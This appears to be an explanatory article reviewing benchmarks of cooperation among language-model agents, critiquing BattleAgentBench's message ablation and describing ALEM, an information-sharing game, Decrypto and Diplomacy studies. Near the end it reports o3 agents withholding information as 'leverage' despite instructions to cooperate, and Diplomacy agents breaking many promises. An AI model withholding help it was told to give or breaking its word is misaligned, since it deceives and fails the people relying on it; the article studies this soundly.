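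Alliances cause a similar problem in stage 6, where a low score might come from an agent that kept a truce. An agent that makes a truce with one rival gives up the chance to score at one of the three enemy bases while the truce lasts, and hitting an ally earns as much as hitting a common enemy. An alliance can still be worthwhile if it helps both agents survive or reach another base.

Readers who know the benchmark only from summaries could miss these limits. *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists agent interactions and "exploitability", or how easily others can take advantage of an agent, among the things BattleAgentBench scores, but none of the metrics that Wang and colleagues define measures either. Other benchmarks try to score teamwork directly. For instance, *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) measures the quality of collaboration as well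 as whether the agents complete their task.

BattleAgentBench could do something similar without changing the game. Its prompts include a record of joint attacks, and the agents' replies contain every request and every decision to keep or end cooperation. An evaluator could use these to count how often a request led to a joint attack and how often an agent fired on a rival it had agreed to help.

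## What happened in BattleAgentBench when the messages were removed?

In 2024, Wang and colleagues ran the three largest tank battles with and without the message channel. The strongest model they tested, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored about a third lower without messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini scored about the same, and most of the weaker models scored higher. Wang and colleagues concluded that only Claude and GPT-4o mini cooperated effectively, and that cooperation among the other models was useless or harmful. The evidence for this is weak because each score is an average of only a few games, and removing the channel probably also changed the prompt.

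### The scores with and without messages

Wang and colleagues tested 11 models. They used four through a paid API (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GLM-4-Flash). The other seven were open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, such as Llama 3 8B. Developers have since released far more capable models, so these 2024 scores don't show what language models can do now.

The models differed greatly in skill even when they played alone. In the two solo stages, Claude covered 79% of the distance to the base on average, GPT-4o mini covered 70%, and no open-weight model covered more than 36%.

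In stage 3, where two copies of the evaluated model work as teammates, Claude averaged 5.3 points and GPT-4o mini 3.3. No other model averaged more than 1.8. Wang and colleagues took these scores as evidence of better collaboration, but good steering could also explain them. They didn't run stage 3 without messages. It would have been a convenient place for that test because, with no rival agents, removing the messages would have affected only the evaluated model.

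BattleAgentBench tested the effect of removing messages in stages 5 to 7, with the usual three games per stage for API models and five for open-weight models. The table gives average scores for some of the models, first with messages and then without. The last column averages the change over the three stages.

| | Stage 5 (fixed teams) | Stage 6 (four rivals) | Stage 7 (both) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
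| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 6.3 → 4.3 | 7.0 → 3.3 | 8.3 → 7.0 | −2.3 |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 5.7 → 4.3 | 4.7 → 3.0 | 2.0 → 4.0 | −0.3 |
| **Yi-1.5-9B** | 1.0 → 1.8 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 2.2 → 5.6 | +1.3 |
| **GLM-4-9B** | 1.0 → 0.6 | 0.6 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 6.0 | +1.7 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 1.0 → 0.0 | 0.8 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 0.8 | −0.3 |
| **Random moves** | 0.2 → not reported | 0.4 → not reported | 0.6 → not reported | – |

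### Did messages help only the two strongest models?

Wang and colleagues report that only Claude and GPT-4o mini scored less without messages and that every other model scored more, but in their results Llama 3 8B also scored less. Its average fell by a third of a point, exactly as much as GPT-4o mini's. If a fall of that size shows that GPT-4o mini cooperated effectively, it shows the same for Llama. Llama also lost a larger share of its original score, a third compared with GPT-4o mini's 8%.

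The harm to weaker models comes mostly from one stage. Without messages, the average score of the nine models other than Claude and GPT-4o mini changed as follows:

- In stage 5, it didn't change.
- In stage 6, it rose by 0.4 points.
- In stage 7, it rose by 2.4 points.

Stage 7 therefore accounts for about 85% of the apparent harm. GLM-4-9B is an extreme case, because its whole gain came from stage 7, where its score rose from 1.0 to 6.0 when messages were removed. Its total for stages 5 and 6 did not change. If stage 7 is left out, five of the nine models scored higher without messages, two scored lower and two scored the same.

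The stage 5 results therefore give no sign that messages generally hurt weaker models when they had only a fixed partner. Stage 7 may differ because it combines permanent teammates with temporary allies, which gives its agents the most complicated cooperation instructions to follow. GPT-4o mini's results also fit this explanation, since without messages it scored lower in stages 5 and 6 but twice as high in stage 7.

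Another puzzle is that removing the messages hurt Claude most in stage 6, where its score fell by more than half. In that stage, Claude had no copy of itself as a teammate and could ally only with Yi-1.5-9B. If messages had helped by letting two agents coordinate their attacks, Claude should have gained more from exchanging them with a capable teammate than with a weak rival.

One possible explanation is that Claude may have persuaded a rival to leave it alone, which would help even if the rival was a poor shot. But Wang and colleagues didn't report how many alliances formed in stage 6, how long they lasted or whether any agent broke one. Without that information, we can't tell from the score alone whether Claude found an ally, tricked one or was lucky.

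### How much of the change could be luck?

When a stage's average covers three games, one extra five-point hit on a base raises it by 1.67 points and the average of the three stages by 0.56 points. The open-weight models played five games per stage, so one extra hit raises their averages by 1 and 0.33 points.

It helps to turn the averages back into total points:

| | Games in each version | Points with messages | Points without messages | Difference |
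|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 9 | 65 | 44 | 21, or about four base hits |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 9 | 37 | 34 | 3, or less than one base hit |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 15 | 15 | 10 | 5, or one base hit |

GPT-4o mini's result is too small to interpret, because one more hit on a base in the games without messages would have reversed it. Wang and colleagues would then have counted the model among those that messages harmed.

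Claude's difference is larger, but whether it is convincing depends on how much scores vary from game to game. Wang and colleagues reported neither error bars nor the scores of individual games, so any estimate has to start from an assumption. A common rule of thumb gives the number of games needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level:

*games in each version ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ size of the effect)²*

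The standard deviation measures how far a typical game's score is from the average. If half of all games include one base hit, the other half include none, and nothing else varies, the standard deviation is 2.5 points. To detect an effect of one point in a single stage, an evaluator would then need about 100 games with messages and 100 without.

This assumption is probably too optimistic for a strong model, which can hit a base several times in one game. If base hits occur at random and average one per game, the standard deviation is 5 points, and the evaluator would need about 400 games in each version.

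The same assumptions give a rough margin of error for Claude. The standard error of a difference between two nine-game averages is the standard deviation times √(2/9), which is 1.2 points under the first assumption and 2.4 under the second. Chance alone often produces differences of up to twice the standard error, so Claude's fall of 2.3 points is borderline under the first assumption and well within the range of chance under the second.

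Claude's score fell in all three stages, which makes luck a little less likely as an explanation. But Wang and colleagues tested 11 models, and even if messages had no effect on any of them, there would be a 43% chance that at least one crossed the 5% significance threshold by luck.

The pattern in stage 7 is harder to attribute to luck, because nine of the 11 models scored higher there without messages. If removing messages made no difference, each model would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and nine or more would rise only about 3% of the time. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests, because stage 7 was singled out after seeing the results for all three stages. Even so, the evidence that something went wrong for most models in stage 7 with messages is stronger than the evidence that messages helped Claude.

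One of the averages may also come from fewer games than planned. Points are whole numbers, so an average over five games must end in .0, .2, .4, .6 or .8. Every average for the open-weight models in stages 5 to 7 fits this pattern except Mistral 7B's 2.3 in stage 7 without messages, which would require a total of 11.5 points. Seven points in three games would give an average that rounds to 2.3, so two of the five games may be missing.

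Later researchers have run more games. *RTSGameBench* (2026), which tests models in short real-time strategy games, including a two-against-two battle, gives win rates over 30 games with 90% confidence intervals. These intervals are still wide. For a model that wins 15 of the 30 games, the interval runs from about 36% to 64%.

O'Neill and colleagues ran their conquest game 162 times with negotiation and 162 times without. The tested agent won 22.2% of its games when it could negotiate and 12.3% when it couldn't. They calculated that chance would produce a difference that large, about 16 wins, roughly 1.3% of the time. In the version without negotiation, only the tested agent was silenced. Its three opponents still held 1,777 private conversations over the 162 games. The result therefore shows the disadvantage of being the only player unable to negotiate, whereas Wang and colleagues silenced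 every player.

### What else changed along with the messages?

Even with enough games, the comparison would show only that the two versions of the game produce different scores. The messages may not be the cause, because the agents probably also received different instructions.

Wang and colleagues printed English and Chinese prompts for all seven stages, but not the prompt they used without messages. The best clue to what they removed is the difference between the prompts for stage 3, which allows cooperation, and stage 4, which doesn't. The stage 4 prompt leaves out:

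- the four cooperation commands
- the suggestion to cooperate
- the record of past joint attacks
- the list of targets that the team attacked in the last round
- the instruction to write a cooperation plan before acting

Stage 4 has no teammates, so its prompt also leaves out teammates' positions. Wang and colleagues kept the teams unchanged in the ablation, so the ablation prompt presumably still identified each agent's teammate. It may or may not have kept the other items.

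Each omission could change the score on its own. A shorter reply gives a weak model fewer chances to make a formatting mistake, and a shorter prompt contains less to distract it. These effects would make messages look more harmful than they are. Removing the cooperation plan could make messages look more helpful than they are. Writing a plan requires an agent to consider where its teammate is and what that teammate is likely to do, which may improve the agent's next move even without a message. If the plan was removed along with the messages, some of Claude's loss might come from thinking less about its teammate.

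*SkillsBench* (2026), which measures whether written instructions help agents complete tasks, has a similar problem. Adding instructions makes the prompt longer, so a better score might come partly from having more text. *SkillsBench* proposes comparing the instructions with random or irrelevant text of the same length, but Wang and colleagues had no similar comparison.

The format accuracy figures suggest that the prompt did matter. The table shows averages over stages 5 to 7, again with the results with messages first and those without messages second.

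| | Correctly formatted replies | Score |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | 100% → 100% | 7.2 → 4.9 |
| **Yi-1.5-9B** | 82% → 92% | 1.7 → 3.0 |
| **Qwen2 7B** | 66% → 82% | 0.9 → 1.5 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | 84% → 60% | 1.0 → 0.7 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 50% → 22% | 0.1 → 0.8 |

Without messages, Yi and Qwen2 made fewer formatting mistakes and scored higher. The simpler reply may have helped them, regardless of any effect the messages had. Llama made many more formatting mistakes and scored lower. In an 80-turn game, its usable replies per tank fell from about 67 to 48, which could easily account for the one base hit it lost.

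Oddly, Llama and Mistral had more trouble with the new format, which should have been simpler. The new prompt may have confused them in some other way. Even more oddly, Mistral's score rose although fewer than a quarter of its replies were usable. If the stage 7 total was seven points, one hit on a base and two on tanks would be enough to reach that total.

Movement accuracy is also hard to interpret. Claude always used the right format, but in stage 6 its movement accuracy fell from 98% to 87% without messages. Each agent can already see where its target is, so it shouldn't need a message to know which way to drive. The fall suggests that the new prompt, or the situations Claude ended up in, made steering harder.

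In stage 7 of BattleAgentBench, GLM-4-Flash's movement accuracy fell from 91% to 61% when the messages were removed, but its score rose from 0.3 to 6.0. Movement accuracy doesn't measure shooting, which earns all the points, so a tank can move accurately and still score almost nothing.

Yi-1.5-9B, which controlled the other tanks, lost its message channel when the evaluated model did. Yi formatted more of its replies correctly without messages, so it probably wasted fewer turns. The evaluated model may therefore have faced more active opponents, which could explain part of Claude's fall.

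A tank that moves at random could have helped separate these effects. It doesn't read prompts or messages, so removing the messages can't directly change how it plays. If its score had also risen in stage 7, the cause would have to be the other tanks or chance. Wang and colleagues reported scores for random moves only in games with messages.

### What one message from Claude shows

Wang and colleagues accepted that the improvement from cooperation was small, even for Claude and GPT-4o mini. They also found what they called basic cooperative strategies in the battle records. Their only published example is the stage 7 turn in which Claude asks its teammate to help attack tank 5.

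According to Claude's written reasoning, the two teammates had agreed to attack tank 1, but Claude had already switched to tank 5 and attacked it in the previous round without doing any damage. It asked its teammate to switch only after that attack. Claude noticed that the two were no longer pursuing the same target and tried to correct this, which is a reasonable use of a message, but it had caused the problem by changing targets before telling its teammate.

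The message contains little that the teammate didn't already know, apart from Claude's intention. The intention could be valuable if the teammate acted on it, but the example doesn't include the teammate's response.

The example is also only one of up to 480 turns, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet controlled two tanks in three stage 7 games of 80 turns each. Wang and colleagues didn't report how often Claude sent requests or how often a joint attack followed. The example shows that Claude could write a relevant request, but not that such requests raised its score.

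### What later researchers have done with the benchmark

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of BattleAgentBench with models from 2025 or 2026. A later version of the paper by Wang and colleagues contains the same scores and no additional games. We therefore do not know whether newer models would gain more from messages in these battles or show the same pattern in stage 7.

Other researchers continue to cite the benchmark, mostly without examining its results. The survey *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (2025) describes the benchmark's seven stages and the abilities they are meant to test. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, also cites it.

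The existing criticisms concern the benchmark's design. O'Neill and colleagues group BattleAgentBench with games too short to give alliances much chance to develop. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *MASTraceBench* that BattleAgentBench and similar benchmarks mainly compare models and reveal little about how working together produces or loses a gain.

Li and colleagues tried to trace such gains directly. In many of their tests, three copies of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, each proposed a solution to the same problem, then exchanged proposals and revised them. The researchers graded each proposal before and after the exchange, as well as the group's final answer. Suppose the three proposals initially score 100%, 33% and 33%, and the final answer scores 67%. The final answer is better than two of the initial proposals but worse than the best one.

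Across six tasks, the final answer was rarely better than the best initial proposal. Discussion often improved the weaker proposals, while the strongest seldom improved and sometimes got worse. Wang and colleagues concluded almost the reverse about strong and weak models. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues compared strong and weak proposals from copies of one model working on a single shared answer. But their method could show whether an agent made a better decision after reading a message than it would have made before, which the tank scores can't show.

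## Can cooperation be separated from skill at the game?

Researchers can partly separate cooperation from skill at the game. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, introduced ALEM, a survival game with one score for ordinary tasks and another for tasks that need several agents. When they removed the message channel, two models' scores on joint tasks fell by more than half, while their scores on ordinary tasks changed much less. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, had a program take over part of the agents' work, which made it easier to tell whether an agent was unable or unwilling to help. Neither test has competing teams, and tests that do haven't yet separated cooperation from skill as clearly.

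### Why one score isn't enough

A strong player can score well even if it ignores its partner, and a weak player may fail to carry out a plan it has agreed to. Suppose three teammates agree to strike a monster at the same moment, and each independently makes the right move with probability *p*. The attack works only if all three succeed, which happens with probability *p*³. A team whose players are each right 90% of the time succeeds in 73% of its attacks, while a team whose players are right 60% of the time succeeds in only 22%. Both teams agreed on the same plan and tried to follow it, but an evaluator who sees only the joint attacks might conclude that one cooperates three times as well as the other.

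Testing agents alone first, as in the easy stages of BattleAgentBench, helps separate cooperation from skill only if the solo test needs the same skills as the team game. Mixing ordinary and joint tasks in one game is better, because the same agents then attempt both under the same conditions.

### How ALEM works

In ALEM, three agents gather resources, craft tools, trade, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. One is a forager, one a miner and one a warrior, and each is best at its own work. A game lasts up to 10,000 steps and ends early if all three die. ALEM tests static cooperation because the team stays the same throughout, and no other team competes with it.

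At each step, an agent chooses an action. It can also send its teammates a message of up to 400 characters and write private notes on a scratchpad. Its prompt includes its last eight observations and actions.

Some trees, ores, monsters and building sites call for more than one agent, in one of two ways:

- In a *synchronous* task, two or three agents act on one target in the same step. To chop a tree together, for example, each has to stand on a different side and face it.
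- In a *handover*, one agent starts the task and another has to finish it within a time window.

Some synchronous tasks always fail if an agent tries them alone. In others, as in the stag hunt, an agent can take a smaller reward by itself or a larger one with its teammates. The game draws these requirements at random for each episode, so agents can't rely on a memorised pattern.

A single number, α, controls how hard it is to work together:

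| | Easy (α = 0.3) | Medium (α = 0.6) | Hard (α = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that a joint task needs all three agents** | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| **Time window for a handover** | 9–17 steps | 5–10 steps | 3–6 steps |
| **Chance that a solo attempt fails where joint action is optional** | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| **Success rate at another role's work** | 70% | 40% | 10% |

Raising α leaves the map and the number of joint tasks unchanged, but it makes some ordinary tasks harder. A warrior who tries to craft a pickaxe, which is the miner's job, fails more often.

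ALEM rewards teams for reaching achievements. Collecting stone is an ordinary achievement, and mining stone together is a joint one. Each counts once per game, whichever agent unlocks it. The two scores are:

*base score = reward from ordinary achievements ÷ maximum of 217*

*coordination score = reward from joint achievements ÷ maximum of 159*

### Strong players that coordinate badly

Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models in homogeneous teams. The table shows some results on Hard, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The strongest of these models date from early 2026, and nobody appears to have published ALEM scores for newer ones.

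| | Games | Base score | Coordination score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 10 | 13.8% (11.2–16.6) | 17.5% (13.5–21.5) |
| **GPT-5.4** | 10 | 11.8% (8.0–15.3) | 4.2% (2.0–6.6) |
| **Gemma 4 31B** | 20 | 7.3% (5.9–8.9) | 8.8% (6.9–10.9) |
| **Gemma 4 26B** | 20 | 5.9% (5.3–6.6) | 9.5% (7.7–11.3) |
| **Three human players** | 1 | 24.4% | 18.9% |

Gemini and GPT-5.4 had similar base scores, but Gemini's coordination score was four times as high. Their total scores, 15.4% for Gemini and 8.6% for GPT-5.4, don't show which part of the score Gemini did better on. GPT-5.4 did help its teammates in simpler ways, averaging 48.9 trades compared with Gemini's 29.3.

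Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller open-weight model, had half of GPT-5.4's base score, and only about 62% of its replies contained a valid action. But its coordination score was more than twice GPT-5.4's.

The two scores also moved separately when Tessera and colleagues trained agents on ALEM with reinforcement learning. After 100 million training steps, the best agents had a base score of 12.2% and a coordination score of 5.6% on Hard. After a billion steps, the base score had risen only to 13.6%, but the coordination score had tripled to 17.6%.

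Tessera and colleagues concluded that coordination is a bottleneck separate from ability at ordinary tasks. Among the language models, though, that conclusion depends heavily on GPT-5.4. Across all 13 models on Hard, the correlation between scores on ordinary and joint tasks is about 0.7, but it rises to 0.94 without GPT-5.4. Models that are better at ordinary tasks are therefore usually better at joint ones too.

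A low coordination score can also have causes other than poor coordination, such as not knowing the rules. Gemma 4 31B scored only 0.7% on coordination when its guide to the game left out how joint tasks work. With those rules, plus hints about which targets needed several agents, it scored 8.8%, but its base score fell from 10.1% to 7.3%, probably because joint tasks took time away from ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 had the full rules, but it may have put ordinary tasks first.

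The base score depends on teammates as well as solo skill. Gemma 4 31B had a base score of 12.8% when it played alone in the same world and 7.3% in the full team game. Teammates can trade resources and divide up the work, but they can also get in each other's way. An agent that cooperates well may therefore raise both its base score and its coordination score.

All these scores are far below 100%, as were the human players'. Three of the researchers played one session on Hard, and their coordination score was close to Gemini's even though they stopped after 455 of the 10,000 steps.

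Most of the language models completed so few joint tasks that raising the difficulty hardly changed their scores. The language models' average total score was about 6% on Easy, Medium and Hard alike, whereas the best agents trained for a billion steps fell from 21.4% on Easy to 15.3% on Hard. Handovers were easier than synchronous tasks because the second agent has some time to arrive. On synchronous tasks that no agent can do alone, Gemini earned 18% of the available reward and the next-best language models earned 9%.

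### What happened without messages, notes or reasoning

Tessera and colleagues then removed parts of the agents' setup one at a time, again on Hard:

| | Gemini base | Gemini coordination | Gemma 4 31B base | Gemma 4 31B coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Full version** | 13.8% | 17.5% | 7.3% | 8.8% |
| **No messages** | 11.6% | 5.3% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| **No scratchpad** | 13.6% | 13.1% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
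| **Less reasoning** | 10.3% | 9.7% | 4.6% | 5.5% |

Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell by 70% and its base score by 16%. Gemma's coordination score fell by 57%, while its base score rose slightly. These separate scores are stronger evidence of an effect on coordination than a fall in one total score, such as Claude's in BattleAgentBench, because if the altered prompt merely made an agent play worse overall, its base score should fall too.

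However, general clumsiness would hurt joint tasks more than ordinary ones, because several agents have to get them right. Without messages, Gemini's base score fell to 84% of its original value. If every joint task needed all three agents, and each was 84% as likely as before to do its part, the coordination score would fall to 0.84³, or 59%, of its original value, which is about 10.4%. The actual score was 5.3%. By this rough estimate, clumsiness could explain at most a little over half of the fall in Gemini's coordination score. It can't explain the fall in Gemma's, because Gemma's base score didn't fall.

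The results don't show exactly how the messages helped. Agents may have used them to coordinate where to stand and when to act, or simply to prompt each other to attempt joint tasks at all. The content of the messages suggests both. In one, a Gemini agent chose a tree that all three agents had to chop together, assigned each agent a side and asked its teammates to wait until everyone was ready. About 36% of Gemini's messages coordinated timing, compared with 22% of Gemma's. Fewer than 2% of either model's messages contained a question, so the agents mostly announced plans and gave instructions.

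Reducing reasoning had a different effect. Tessera and colleagues turned it off for Gemma and set it to the lowest available level for Gemini. Both of Gemma's scores fell by about 37%, as expected if it had become worse at the game in general. Gemini's coordination score fell by 45% and its base score by 25%. By the same rough calculation as before, a general loss of skill could fully account for both of Gemini's drops.

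Removing the scratchpad lowered Gemini's coordination score by 4.4 percentage points and left its base score almost unchanged. It made little difference to Gemma's coordination. One possible reason is that the two models wrote different kinds of notes. About 69% of Gemini's notes contained a plan with several steps in order, compared with 33% of Gemma's. Gemma's notes mostly repeated details that the next prompt would contain. Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, classified the notes this way without seeing which model wrote them. Tessera and colleagues didn't check its classifications against human ones.

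### Do mixed teams coordinate worse?

Tessera and colleagues also tested six mixed teams on Hard, with 10 games for most teams and 20 for the all-Gemma team. They compared each team's scores with the average of its three members' scores when each played alongside copies of itself. All six teams had lower coordination scores than this average, by 3.3 percentage points overall. Five had higher base scores, and the average gain was 1.1 points.

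The last two columns compare each mixed team's coordination score with that of its weakest member in a homogeneous team.

| Warrior, forager, miner | Change in base | Change in coordination | Mixed team's coordination | Weakest member's coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 4 E4B, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B** | +1.1 | −1.3 | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| **Gemini, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B** | +2.0 | −2.9 | 7.3% | 4.2% |
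| **Gemini, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B** | +0.5 | −2.2 | 7.4% | 4.2% |
| **GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B** | +1.8 | −3.0 | 3.7% | 4.2% |
| **Gemini, Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B** | −0.1 | −6.9 | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| **Gemma 4 26B, Gemma 4 31B, Gemini** | +1.0 | −3.3 | 8.6% | 8.8% |

Tessera and colleagues suggest that different models may struggle to align their plans and ways of communicating. But differences in skill could produce a similar pattern. If a joint task needs all three agents, the weakest one limits the team, so the coordination score should fall below the members' average. An ordinary achievement counts even if only one agent unlocks it, so the strongest agent can raise the base score above the average.

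In three of the six teams, the coordination score was between the weakest member's score and the average, which fits this explanation. The team with Gemini as warrior and two Gemma models is harder to explain. It scored 5.0%, although each of its members scored at least 8.8% with copies of itself. When the same three models swapped roles, they scored 8.6%, so some of the loss came from how the roles were assigned or from chance.

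### When agents don't help although it costs them nothing

ALEM can show that a team coordinates badly, but not whether its members were unable or unwilling to help. Yadav and colleagues built a simpler game to distinguish the two. Ten copies of one model work in an imaginary company for 20 rounds. Between them, they hold 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task requires four specific pieces. A public directory lists who holds what, and agents can send as many messages as they like.

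An agent that sends a piece loses nothing and keeps a copy, but it also earns nothing, because only the agent that submits a finished task gets credit for it. However, every agent is instructed to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate, so an agent that follows its instructions should send whatever others ask for. Like ALEM, the game tests static cooperation with no rival team.

A simple program that requests every piece it needs, answers every request and submits each finished task at once completes an average of 204 tasks. Yadav and colleagues used this as the ceiling for eight models from 2025, which they ran five times each. They also ran two altered versions of the game:

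- With *automatic requests*, a program asks for every missing piece, and the agents decide whether to send it. Yadav and colleagues took a low score as a sign that agents were unwilling to help.
- With *automatic replies*, a program sends every piece that an agent asks for. The agents only have to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a low score suggests that they were unable to do the work.

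The table gives some of the results as percentages of the ceiling.

| | Ordinary game | Automatic requests | Automatic replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI o3** | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| **OpenAI o3-mini** | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | 6% | 30% | 14% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 79% | 99% | 89% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was willing to share but bad at asking for what it needed, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both versions. Yadav and colleagues classed o3, o3-mini and GPT-5 mini as unwilling because they did almost perfectly when a program handled the sharing and very badly when they had to handle it themselves.

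The case is convincing for o3. The agents wrote private thoughts before each turn, and 39% of o3's mentioned withholding information, using it as leverage or putting its own tasks first. None of the thoughts from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 did. The o3 agent described one piece as "a great bargaining chip", although the game has no trading and the agents share a goal.

The case is much weaker for o3-mini. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the program took over its requests, although this gave it less to do. In the ordinary game, it had answered 95% of requests, and only 0.1% of its private thoughts mentioned withholding or leverage. The automatic requests may have produced more messages than it could handle, since the number of messages per finished task rose from 4 to 23. It also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95% in the ordinary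 game. A low score with automatic requests can therefore reflect a lack of skill as well as unwillingness to cooperate.

### Which remedies worked

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the ordinary game. The first gave the agents explicit steps (ask for what you need, send what others request, submit at once). The second paid the sender a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece it shared. The third hid other agents' earnings, public system messages and the agents' own earlier thoughts. The table shows how the number of finished tasks changed.

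| | Explicit steps | Bonus for sharing | Hidden earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI o3** | +83% | +191% | +22% |
| **OpenAI o3-mini** | +25% | +20% | +29% |
| **GPT-5 mini** | +99% | +75% | +49% |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | +78% | +47% | +26% |
| **GPT-4.1 mini** | +64% | +20% | +114% |
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | +6% | −5% | −15% |

The bonus helped o3 most, raising its average from 34 to 100 tasks, still only half the ceiling. This fits the view that o3 was able to share but lacked an incentive to do so without the bonus.

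GPT-5 mini fits the classification less well. Yadav and colleagues had classed it as unwilling, but explicit steps helped it more than the bonus did, which they interpreted as a sign of limited competence. However, the steps include a direct order to send what others request, so they could also help an unwilling agent.

Hiding earnings more than doubled GPT-4.1 mini's output, though only from 12 tasks to 25. Seeing a ranking may have made some agents compete with their colleagues. But because the researchers hid several things at once, a shorter and less distracting prompt may have helped too.

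Yadav and colleagues also concluded that a model's general capability doesn't predict how well it cooperates. They found a correlation of only 0.16 between the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, and the number of tasks each model finished. With eight models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The number of finished tasks also depends on both skill and willingness to cooperate, which their altered games were meant to separate.

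### Separating skill from cooperation when teams compete

Winning a competitive game doesn't by itself show whether a team cooperated well or was just skilled at the game. *PillagerBench* (2025) pits teams against each other in the video game Minecraft and introduces its own system, TactiCrafter, which did better than random play and other language-model agents. The paper presents this as evidence of strong tactics and cooperation, but better tactics alone could have produced the same result.

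One solution is to choose a game that needs little skill apart from communication. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025) uses a board game in which two partners share four secret keywords. Each turn, one partner gives three public hints to help the other guess a code, while a rival listens and tries to guess it too. The pair loses after two wrong guesses by the partner or two right guesses by the rival. The benchmark counts these separately. Wrong guesses by the partner show that the pair misunderstood each other, and right guesses by the rival show that the hints were too obvious.

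They also recorded ten games by human pairs and then replaced the human guesser with a model, keeping the original hints so that every model had the same partner. The human guessers had made 11 mistakes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, made about 13 on average, and GPT-4o, from 2024, made about 17. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because their partners had written the hints for them. It also has no equivalent of ALEM's base score, so a wrong guess could come from a poor grasp of word meanings or from misjudging what the partner had in mind.

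*MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating cooperation from skill, in battles between teams of five. It measured teamwork separately from wins, for example by counting how often two or more teammates did damage at the same moment. A team of agents running Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, won none of its 90 games against nine computer-controlled teams. Two or more of its agents did damage at the same moment 1.1 times per game, compared with 45.7 times for its opponents. The paper concluded that the agents followed the rules but didn't play as a team.

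Skill is still a confound because the Qwen agents hardly attacked. They used their basic abilities 11% as often as their opponents did. If two agents act independently and each acts 11% as often, their actions will coincide about 1% as often (0.11²). Qwen's joint attacks were about 2% as frequent as its opponents', which is roughly what one would expect from passive agents, whether or not they tried to cooperate. The agents also played with reasoning turned off and no memory of earlier turns. Hawili and colleagues caution that the result doesn't show how well larger models would coordinate.

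Hawili and colleagues also corrected for how active a team is. They recorded when each agent used its strongest ability, then shifted each agent's timings at random to estimate how often two agents would use theirs close together by chance. When an expert human controlled all five agents, 89% of these uses came within four moves of a teammate's, compared with about 60% by chance. Their best team trained by reinforcement learning reached 57%, no better than chance, although it had beaten every other computer-controlled team in the ranking. Applying the same correction to a language-model team would show whether its agents time their attacks together or merely attack often.

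## Do rivals form temporary alliances, and do they keep them?

Language-model agents readily make deals with their rivals but often fail to keep them. Much of the evidence comes from *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate and then give orders that need not match what they said. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked the promises of four models from 2025 and counted 35% to 51% of them as broken, though some of these were probably mistakes rather than betrayals. In the simpler conquest game of O'Neill and colleagues, agents running models from 2025 and early 2026 kept 70% to 78% of their explicit promises.

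### How *Diplomacy* works

Seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each centre supports one army or fleet, so a player who captures centres can build more units. A player who holds 18 centres, more than half, wins. The survivors can also agree to a draw, and about half of all games end that way.

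Each year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. In each turn, the players first talk, either privately or in front of everyone. Each player then secretly writes orders for all their units, and all the orders take effect at once. No rule requires players to keep the promises they made.

Alliances matter because an attack needs more units than the defence to succeed. Suppose France has an army in Burgundy and wants Munich, where Germany has one army. One against one is a standoff, so France's army stays in Burgundy. If Italy orders its army in Tyrolia to support the attack, France has two against one and takes Munich. Italy's army doesn't move and Italy gains nothing directly, so Italy will usually want a favour in return.

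Italy can also promise support and do something else. While France's armies are busy in the east, an Italian army in Piedmont could move into an undefended Marseilles. France would find out only when everyone's orders became public.

### How Duffy and colleagues counted broken promises

Duffy and colleagues wrote a program that lets language models play *Diplomacy* without special training. In their main test, the evaluated model played France in 20 games. Devstral Small, an open-weight reference model with 24 billion parameters, controlled the other six powers. The agents exchanged three rounds of messages before giving their orders, and the games ran until the in-game year 1925 at the latest.

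After negotiating, each agent wrote itself a private note in which it summarised the talks, listed the moves it had agreed to, stated whether it intended to make them, and rated every other power on a five-step scale from enemy to ally.

To track promises, the researchers analysed eight games for each of four models. They used two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o as judges:

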